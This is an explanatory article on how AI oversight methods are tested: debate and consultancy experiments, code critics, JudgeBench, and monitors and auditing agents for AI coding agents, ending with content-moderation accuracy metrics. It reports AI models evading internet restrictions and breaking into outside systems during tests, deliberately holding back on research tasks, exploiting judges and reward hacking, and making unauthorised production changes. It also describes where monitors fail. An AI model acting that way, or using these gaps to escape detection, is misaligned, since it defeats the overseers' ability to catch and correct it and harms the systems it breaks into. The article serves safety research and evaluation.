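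Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted its original answer every time, they would have scored 75%.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. But they did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones an overseer most needs to get right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

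The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. People with the list scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%.

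Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened later in the experiment, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and a person who confirms one may come to trust the conclusion too.

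Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small, its scores varied widely, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, the result gives little reason to think that showing reviewers a model's answer makes them better at checking it.

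### How debate works

In *debate*, the judge hears from two AIs instead of one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge then doesn't have to find the flaw in a false argument, because the other debater has an incentive to point it out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY:

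1. Two copies of a model read a story and a question with two possible answers. The judge sees the question and the answers but not the story.
2. The researchers assign each copy one of the answers to defend. Both write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, for a total of three rounds. Software marks which quotations really appear in the story.
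4. The judge reads the whole debate and chooses an answer.

In *consultancy*, a comparison condition, a single model defends an assigned answer while the judge questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model expected to persuade the judge. Judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. To see why, the researchers gave debaters ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, with separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. When two copies of the same debater meet, the gap between these ratings determines how often the judge should choose the right answer:

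accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 0 points gives 50%, and a gap of 200 points gives 76%. The gap widened as debaters became more persuasive, so persuasive skill was more helpful to the side defending the truth.

The answer key in this experiment also depends on human agreement. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Those readers had access to the full text of the story, so their agreement is good evidence of the right answer, but the selection leaves out any question on which careful readers disagree.

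### When the judge lacks skill instead of a text

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial handicap. A future AI may be better than its overseers at mathematics or biology, and showing them quotations would not close that gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

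Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who always trusts the consultant gets only half the answers right. When Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the tasks with a hidden text, and even on those tasks judges did no better than if they had read the text themselves. On the other tasks, debate made little difference or gave mixed results.

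The researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. When the AI argued alone, it convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued against that choice, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

This exchange can be worthwhile even if it lowers the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. With a consultant, the judge accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and rejects 10% of its wrong ones. With a debate, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy falls from 86.5% to 85%, but the judge catches four times as many errors. Reporting only overall accuracy would make the debate look like a failure.

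### Recent debate results

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people without using a hidden text. In five experiments with 507 participants in total, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight or a test flight. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

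Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single consultant made them more confident but no more accurate (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is better evidence for debate than the story experiments, because these judges lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the people who read debates started below 50%, so guessing again would have raised their score. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts in each field check them.

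Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence after reading the debate, group accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before they read it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The large models probably knew most of the facts already, and the small one may have been unable to tell which arguments were good.

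Panels of identical models also tended to settle on wrong answers. Carro and colleagues gave some judges on each panel a true belief about the topic and the others a false one, then had the panel discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time but switched to one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, but it is another reason to avoid panels whose members are likely to share mistakes.

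Debate depends on the truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, which may not always be the case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident in the truth. Even when people were at least 90% confident in their answers, 45% of those answers were wrong. A judge who needs help therefore can't rely on a false argument sounding weaker, so the opposing debater has to expose it in a way the judge can check.

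Overseeing stronger AIs may be harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games, including debate and one that involves hiding malicious code. Every method worked less often as the overseen AI became stronger relative to its overseer.

Most of these experiments only use debate to help a judge answer questions, although proponents of debate also want to use it to train models. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts. In one, training with debate reduced *reward hacking*, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

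### Letting the consultants settle their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models to cooperate instead of compete. They used very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In each round, both models looked for the *crux*, the point on which their disagreement depended. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model read the discussion and gave the final answer.

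| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after the models try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

After debate, the judge was no more accurate than someone picking one of the two proposed answers at random. Accuracy was much higher after cooperation, but it would have been slightly higher still if the judge had always trusted the stronger model.

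The judge had little to do with the result. If it accepts any answer that the two models agree on, its accuracy is approximately

accuracy = P(models agree on the right answer) + q × P(models still disagree)

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions. Even raising q from 0.5, which is guessing, to a perfect 1 could therefore add at most two percentage points. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

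Cooperation may be a good way to combine the knowledge of two honest advisers, but it provides almost no check on them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason in good faith. If both models make the same mistake, or one persuades the other to accept it, the judge will nearly always approve it. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation, probably because they could follow the arguments.

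### Critics, planted bugs and natural bugs

A simpler form of help is a *critic*, a model that points out faults in a piece of work. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They tested it on bugs that people had planted and on ChatGPT's own bugs that human reviewers had noticed. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported some bugs that didn't exist.

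Planted bugs let researchers measure recall without relying on a reviewer to find the bug first. But people may plant different kinds of bugs from those a model makes. A person might delete a check for negative numbers, while a model might write a program that solves the wrong problem. A critic trained on planted bugs may also get better at spotting the habits of the people who plant them.

Natural bugs are the ones that matter in practice, but the test can include only those that somebody has found. Suppose a codebase contains 300 natural bugs and reviewers have found 100 of them. A critic catches 90 of those 100, but only 40 of the 200 that the reviewers missed. It scores 90% on known bugs, although it has caught only 130 of the 300, or 43%. A critic that caught more of the bugs reviewers missed would not score any higher. The score on natural bugs therefore has some of the same bias as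 an agreement score, even though every bug in the test is real.

A critic that does well on planted bugs but poorly on natural ones has probably learned to spot patterns in how people plant bugs. A critic that does well on both is more promising, but it could still miss the natural bugs that people miss. Neither score counts false alarms, which need measuring on code known to be sound. In the OpenAI study, people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

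Later work suggests that finding faults can be harder than doing the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct program for the same problem. A developer can't assume that a model that codes well will also review code well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critics as a way to improve the signal used to train other models. The judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, and in the debate version it also saw a critic's verdict or argument. According to Carro and colleagues, adding the critic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

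### JudgeBench

Hidden answers can also test an AI judge that works without help. Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024) created *JudgeBench* for this purpose because crowd preferences are a poor guide on hard questions. If people can't tell which of two proofs is valid, they may prefer the better-written one.

JudgeBench turns existing sets of difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of responses. It labels the better response in each pair by correctness rather than by human preference. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, it has 350 pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first response won't help it.

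Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models were right 59% to 64% of the time. GPT-4, an older model, had agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, excluding ties. The two tests use different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a judge that is good at predicting which answer people will like can still be poor at telling which answer to a difficult question is correct.

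Current judges do much better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two JudgeBench scores for each judge: 93.5% and 80.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% and 87.0% for Qwen 3.6-27B, and 71.4% and 66.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even the lowest score is well above 50%. At the highest scores, mistakes in the answer key begin to matter, as they did with the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges grade much worse on questions they can't answer themselves, so a high score may also not carry over to judging a more capable model.

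### Are checkable tasks representative?

All of these experiments require somebody to know the right answer. People most need oversight on tasks where nobody knows the answer, so a method could pass every experiment and still fail on those tasks.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Some of that work is easy to check, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. Other parts require judgements on which experts disagree and people make systematic errors. For example, researchers may train a small model to deceive people and find a method that exposes the deception. Somebody then has to decide how well this result carries over to a far more capable model that might be hiding its goals.

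That question has a right answer, but the experts have no answer key when they have to decide. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal a mistake, but here a mistaken judgement could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found out.

Debate helped a great deal when the judge lacked access to a text but much less when the judge lacked skill, even though all of those tasks had clear answers. So it would be risky to assume that the results carry over to tasks that differ even more.

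One reply is that overseers can break a difficult question into smaller ones, check those, and combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues accept that experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, but argue that breaking up the task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. It is still an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in safety research.

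For splitting a difficult question to help, the parts may have to be much easier than the whole. Suppose a judge gets the whole question right 60% of the time. Researchers split it into five parts, and the final verdict is right only if the judge gets all five right. If the judge is 90% accurate on each part and the mistakes are independent, the final verdict is right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, which is no improvement. At 95% accuracy per part, it is right 77% of the time.

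Debate could avoid some of this loss. If an argument has five steps and one is wrong, the opposing debater can point to that step, and the judge has to assess only that one. A judge who is 90% accurate on single steps would then be right about 90% of the time. This depends on the opponent finding the faulty step, and on the argument having a single step that determines whether it is correct.

Safety assessments often lack such a step because they combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they provide little more evidence than one paper if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave. A judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Existing oversight methods have no good way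 to deal with this.

Better test tasks could narrow the gap. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on judgements that are hard for non-experts but that experts can make reliably, as in sandwiching. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The model and the judge would weigh the evidence available partway through the project, when the outcome was still uncertain, and researchers could then score them against the project's final results.

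## Monitors and auditing agents for AI systems

A company that monitors its own AI agents has no complete set of correct answers to check the monitor against, because nobody knows how often the agents misbehaved. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, the monitor had processed tens of millions of records in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and had found others.

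That last figure sounds like perfect recall, but like a code critic's score on bugs that reviewers have already found, it covers only the cases that people noticed. For a monitor that flags everything employees notice,

recall = n + (1 − n) × m

where n is the share of bad cases that employees notice and m is the share of unnoticed cases that the monitor flags. If employees notice 10% of bad cases, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. OpenAI's monitor found some unreported cases, so m was above zero, but nobody can count the cases that both the monitor and the employees missed.

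All three tools in the earlier example of 10,000 records would score 100% on this measure, and so would a monitor that flagged everything. A perfect score is also weaker evidence when employees have reported few cases. If they had reported only ten, a monitor that catches 75% of such cases would have about a 6% chance of flagging all ten.

### From a flag to a response

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from an AI policy research group, argues that OpenAI's figure shows little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. An engineer will probably notice if an agent deletes the folder she is working in. She is less likely to notice if it slightly weakens a safety test, which may also be harder for a monitor to detect. The monitor's success on obvious cases therefore may not carry over to subtle ones.

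Both OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are records that staff have constructed to contain harmful actions. GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of their models' outputs they monitor, for each type of use
2. report what share of synthetic attacks get through the whole pipeline to a human reviewer
3. report what share of those the reviewers then escalate
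4. report how long it takes to detect an attack
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

The first three matter because losses compound across stages. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, the monitor flags 90% of the bad records it reads, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them. The company then catches 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 62% of bad records, although no single stage loses more than 20%.

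In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described testing a second stage of monitoring, which discards 95% of one monitor's flags and summarises the rest for researchers. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise, all of which the current monitor had flagged, into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. With only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also said that it regularly changes the filters without checking how this affects recall.

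The second stage also missed real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass either on to a researcher, probably because it focuses on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. A test of the monitor alone would have counted both flags as successes.

A monitor also misses any activity it isn't run on. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring. Later in 2026, OpenAI models under internal test got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the monitors did not catch this because they weren't running on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to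 training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. A single coverage figure can hide such a gap, which is a good reason to report coverage separately for each type of use.

Delay can also make a correct flag less useful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes another OpenAI incident in which the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

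Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research also found no published test of the human reviewers who read the flagged records. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Other industries already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the organisers know. Such a test would measure the reviewers' own error rate, but it would probably overestimate how much they catch in ordinary work, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

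### Reading only the flagged records

Companies usually send people only the records that a monitor has flagged. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this flagging rate implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

Reviewers can estimate a monitor's precision by reading a random sample of the records it flags. If they read 50 and find that 20 are truly bad, precision is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. But Anthropic uses automatic filters and summaries to pick out the 50 most worrying flags. This is sensible for finding trouble, but the share of those 50 that turn out to be bad will probably overstate the monitor's overall precision.

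No number of flagged records can show recall, because the missed cases are all among the unflagged ones. Suppose a monitor reads a million records and flags 1,000, of which 300 are bad. Its precision is 30%. Its recall depends on how many bad records are among the other 999,000:

| Bad records the monitor missed | Recall | Chance that a random sample of 1,000 unflagged records contains none of them |
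|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 75% | 90% |
| 900 | 25% | 41% |
| 2,700 | 10% | 7% |

A random sample of unflagged records gives some information about recall, but not much when bad cases are rare. If reviewers read n of these records and find nothing bad, they can be 95% confident that the rate of bad cases among unflagged records is below about 3/n. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 300 bad cases and leaves a million records unflagged. If reviewers find nothing bad in a sample of 1,000 unflagged records, the 95% bound still allows about 3,000 missed cases, which would mean a recall of only 9%.

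To show that recall is at least 75%, reviewers would need a clean sample of about 30,000 records. At ten minutes per record, this would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. At 50 records a week, it would take more than eleven years. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad records in the sample, they need to read twice as many records to reach the same conclusion.

Sampling some records more heavily can reduce the number a company has to read. It might read one in 100 of the records that came close to triggering a flag, and one in 100,000 of the rest. Each bad record found in the first group then stands for 100, and each one in the second for 100,000. This works well if most missed cases came close to being flagged, but badly if the monitor gives low scores to some types of bad record, because the estimate will then depend on a handful of records from the second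 group.

Small random samples can still rule out common failures. Anthropic says its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated tests of behaviour. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by searching for particular text, or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores, and they did not find many important misses. This is useful evidence that the monitor doesn't often overlook serious misbehaviour, but weak evidence about behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts.

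A later investigation at Anthropic shows how a search can miss cases. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found another set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a simple first stage to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is reassuring, but it again shows recall only on cases that people had already noticed.

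### Two tests of Bloom

An auditing tool is designed to provoke misbehaviour rather than wait for it to appear in ordinary work. Gupta and colleagues tested Anthropic's tool Bloom in two ways. They first compared judges' scores with their own on 40 transcripts, and the best judge reached a rank correlation of 0.86. They then looked at the few transcripts that the judge had scored low and a person high, or the reverse, and found no systematic error. Some were highly technical or full of jargon, and others showed borderline behaviour that people could interpret differently.

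When a monitor and a human reviewer score a borderline transcript differently, both scores may be reasonable. If they disagree about a highly technical transcript, one of the scores is probably based on a misunderstanding of what happened, and it may well be the human reviewer's.

The second test did not use human scores. The researchers took ten quirks, such as self-promotion or forming an emotional bond with the user, and wrote hidden instructions that made a Claude model show each one. For each quirk, Bloom generated 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions. Neither the model talking to the Claude model nor the judge could see the instructions. The instructed model scored clearly higher for nine of the ten quirks.

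The exception was self-promotion. The researchers had to read the transcripts to find that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to. This would be a failure in a simple count, but Bloom's result was correct because the two models behaved alike. Researchers who plant a quirk know which model has the instructions, but not whether the other model lacks the trait.

The planted quirks tested the whole process, including whether Bloom could bring out the behaviour at all. This depended on which model held the conversations. For a quirk called "increasing pep", the same judge gave the instructed and ordinary models average scores about six points apart when most models held the conversations, but only one point apart when GPT-5 did. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores on finished transcripts could not have revealed this problem, because a judge can only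 score behaviour that appears in the transcript.

Comparing a judge's scores with human scores can reveal other faults. For example, a judge may score everything too high but still separate the instructed models from the ordinary ones. The 40 transcripts also included borderline behaviour, whereas a model explicitly told to behave oddly often does so blatantly.

### Auditing agents on planted behaviours

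In July 2025 Anthropic reported a similar test of auditing agents, which investigated models without human help. Its 2026 risk report lists that result along with several later ones:

| Models with planted behaviour | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quirks, planted through instructions | Auditing agent | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four models made subtly misaligned by realistic variants of normal training | Auditing agent | Rated all four worse than comparable models |
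| Three models trained to undermine Anthropic, alongside two harmless ones | Auditing agent and a person | Identified all three and neither harmless model |
| One model whose misbehaviour rarely or never arose in the tests | Audit before release | Missed it |

One of the three quirks that the agent missed was a tendency to hold back quietly on research tasks. This is easy to mistake for a lack of ability, so a human reviewer might well have missed it too. The planted instructions made it possible to recognise the miss.

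The auditing agents' successes call for some caution. Anthropic says that researchers worked hard to make the bad behaviour difficult to discover in only one of its major exercises, and human investigators carried out that one. The agents' good results therefore mostly come from models whose faults nobody had tried very hard to hide. Only one of the tests in the table included harmless models to check for false alarms. It used only two, so an auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would have had a 25% chance of passing.

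The model that the audit missed misbehaved in situations that Anthropic considered plausible in real use but that did not come up in the tests. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. An audit can warn a company about a model's behaviour before release, but only if the audit brings that behaviour out. Monitors can catch behaviour in situations that no tester thought to create, though often only after the agent has acted.

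More recent results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus, a model its developers had intentionally trained to be misaligned, from ordinary released models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a much narrower test, a simulation based on the break-in at Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight released models never did. The result was clear partly because the test's designers already knew what kind of attack to look for.

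### Miss rates and false alarms

Tests of monitors can use planted faults on a larger scale. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, collected 1,505 pairs of responses, or 3,010 samples in all. Each pair contains a harmless response and a bad one to the same task, so a monitor can't do well just by treating some tasks as suspicious. They report two scores:

miss rate = bad samples not flagged / all bad samples

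false alarm rate = harmless samples flagged / all harmless samples

A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%, so neither rate is enough alone. Among the 22 models tested, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts helped them catch open safety violations, but it also made them flag many more harmless responses.

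Half of the samples are bad, so precision on this test does not apply to ordinary traffic, where bad records are much rarer. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 3% would have a precision of 97% on a test like this. On a million records containing 100 bad ones, it would flag 90 bad records and about 30,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.3%. The miss rate and false alarm rate can still apply to ordinary traffic if the records are similar to those in the test.

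Some of the benchmark's labels are more certain than others. The tests of whether a model gives in to a misleading hint use questions with known answers, so a response that adopts the wrong answer is bad by definition. For *specification gaming*, where a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task properly, two experts had to agree that a response was bad. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes disputed cases, which are likely to be harder for monitors too. The labels for answers to harmful requests come from people's earlier preferences between responses. So on part of this benchmark, a monitor's score still measures how well it agrees with people.

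### Known faults and uncertain severity

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as monitors on 2,904 coding sessions. An AI agent edited real sessions to insert one of five kinds of failure, such as exposing a password or deleting something without permission. A filter removed sessions that no longer looked realistic. Each monitor was told which kind of failure to look for, but not what had been inserted or where, and rated the failure's severity from 1 to 10.

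The editor's record shows which failure it inserted, but the failure's severity is a matter of judgement. Several AI models that knew about the inserted failure scored its severity, then reviewed and corrected the scores until they settled on a reference rating. The researchers improved this process until its ratings matched their own intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. Apollo warns that the result is circular, because a monitor scores well by agreeing with other AI models.

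Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation with the reference, at 0.90, but its correlation with Claude Sonnet 5 was higher, at 0.93. Models from the same company also tended to differ from the reference in the same direction on the same sessions, with correlations of up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models. The best combinations in Apollo's test always included models from different companies.

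Even when the monitors recognised the same failure, they sometimes rated its severity very differently. In one session, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process and made hard-to-reverse changes to real data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, because the fix was correct and the run had finished without errors. A company that reviewed every session rated 7 or above would review this one if it used GPT-5.5 as its monitor, but not if it used either Claude model.

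In a case like this, a company first has to decide how serious the behaviour is. If its managers consider unauthorised changes to production data serious, Sonnet 4.6 needs different instructions. Results for the worst cases are also less certain, because only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had a reference severity of 10.

### Failures that nobody thought to plant

People also choose the planted faults, so these tests cover only failures that someone has imagined. The four break-ins by Claude models show how serious this limit can be. Anthropic says it did not anticipate them in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated and that could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It added such a test only after the break-ins.

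Training a monitor on known faults may not prepare it for new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. Even after training on their full collection of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% for the untrained model. Anyone who tested the monitor only on the kinds of fault in its training data would have thought it had greatly improved.

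The effect on recall can be written as

recall = k × c + (1 − k) × u

where k is the share of real misbehaviour that belongs to kinds covered by the tests, c is the monitor's recall on those kinds, and u is its recall on everything else. If the tests cover 70% of real misbehaviour and the monitor catches 95% of it, overall recall could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. In practice k is unknown as well. Planted faults can therefore prove that a monitor has a particular weakness, but they can't prove that it has no others.

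Comparing a monitor with human reviewers also has this problem, and in one respect is worse than testing it on planted failures. Reviewers have to recognise a failure when they read the record, often in a few minutes. Someone who plants a failure only has to think of it, and can take a week to design one that colleagues would overlook. They will still know afterwards whether the monitor found it.

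Researchers can also introduce a cause of faults and see what behaviour follows. In Anthropic's test with four subtly misaligned models, they chose the flawed training conditions but did not script everything the models did. Alternatively, one team can keep some kinds of fault secret from the monitor's developers. People still have to imagine the secret faults, but the faults are new to the monitor, so they give a rough idea of how it performs on unexpected ones.

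Real incidents are the best source of faults that nobody imagined. After the break-ins, Anthropic ran its monitors on transcripts of the first three. New monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught the behaviour. New monitors that read the agents' reasoning afterwards would have caught two of the incidents but missed the one Anthropic considered most concerning.

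## Content moderation and the replacement of human reviewers

Social media platforms were measuring their human reviewers' mistakes long before language models could review posts. They usually have people, often with more training or more time, relabel a sample of posts. Platforms now use this method to decide whether a model can replace a reviewer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given models about half of its review requests and says they make fewer mistakes than people.

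### How platforms measure mistakes

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, and people who label those posts again find that 900 broke the rules. The platform's precision is then 90%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this procedure for Facebook and Instagram, using a sample of the posts Meta has acted on. Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement. This helps with random mistakes but not with ones that all three tend to make.

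If another 600 posts broke the rules but stayed up, the platform's recall is 900/1,500, or 60%. Recall is as hard to measure here as it is for monitors, so Facebook and YouTube instead estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to violating posts. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring how much of the air is nitrogen dioxide. YouTube calls its version the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the viewed videos to reviewers and calculates the rate from their decisions.

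Prevalence can't be converted into recall, because it counts views instead of posts. A platform that misses 600 posts, each seen once, has the same prevalence as one that misses a single post seen 600 times.

Small labelling errors also matter a great deal when violations are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how Pinterest estimates prevalence and give a formula for the effect of such errors:

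measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true prevalence, r is the share of violating content that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of harmless content that it wrongly marks as violating. Suppose one view in 1,000 goes to a violating post, and the labeller recognises 90% of violations and wrongly marks one harmless post in 1,000. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, even though about 99.9% of the labels are correct.

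Measuring rare violations also requires large samples. Pinterest samples posts more heavily if they have many views or if its safety models give them high risk scores, then corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates how common violations are. Violating posts were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone.

### The 2019 advisory report and appeals

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance, to assess its published figures. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University chaired the group, whose members were paid (Princeton SPIA, 2019).

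Facebook was already auditing its reviewers by checking their judgements against an internal "correct" interpretation of its rules. According to Plumb, in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the company's own summary of the findings, the group considered this audit well designed, "if executed as described". The group did not check whether it was executed that way. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) confirms that members had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the figures. They therefore did not establish how many mistakes reviewers made.

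Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes the auditor's opinion that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated under criteria Meta had specified. But the auditor warned that other acceptable measurement techniques could give materially different results.

The advisory group made 15 recommendations, the first of which was that Facebook release its accuracy rates. Facebook replied that accuracy was hard to define because reasonable people disagree about some posts, and said it would look for a measure that accounted for this. It rejected a proposal to compare reviewers' judgements with users' interpretations of the rules, since users often didn't know the rules. That objection is fair if the aim is to check whether reviewers apply the policy as Facebook intends, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether users can tell what the policy forbids.

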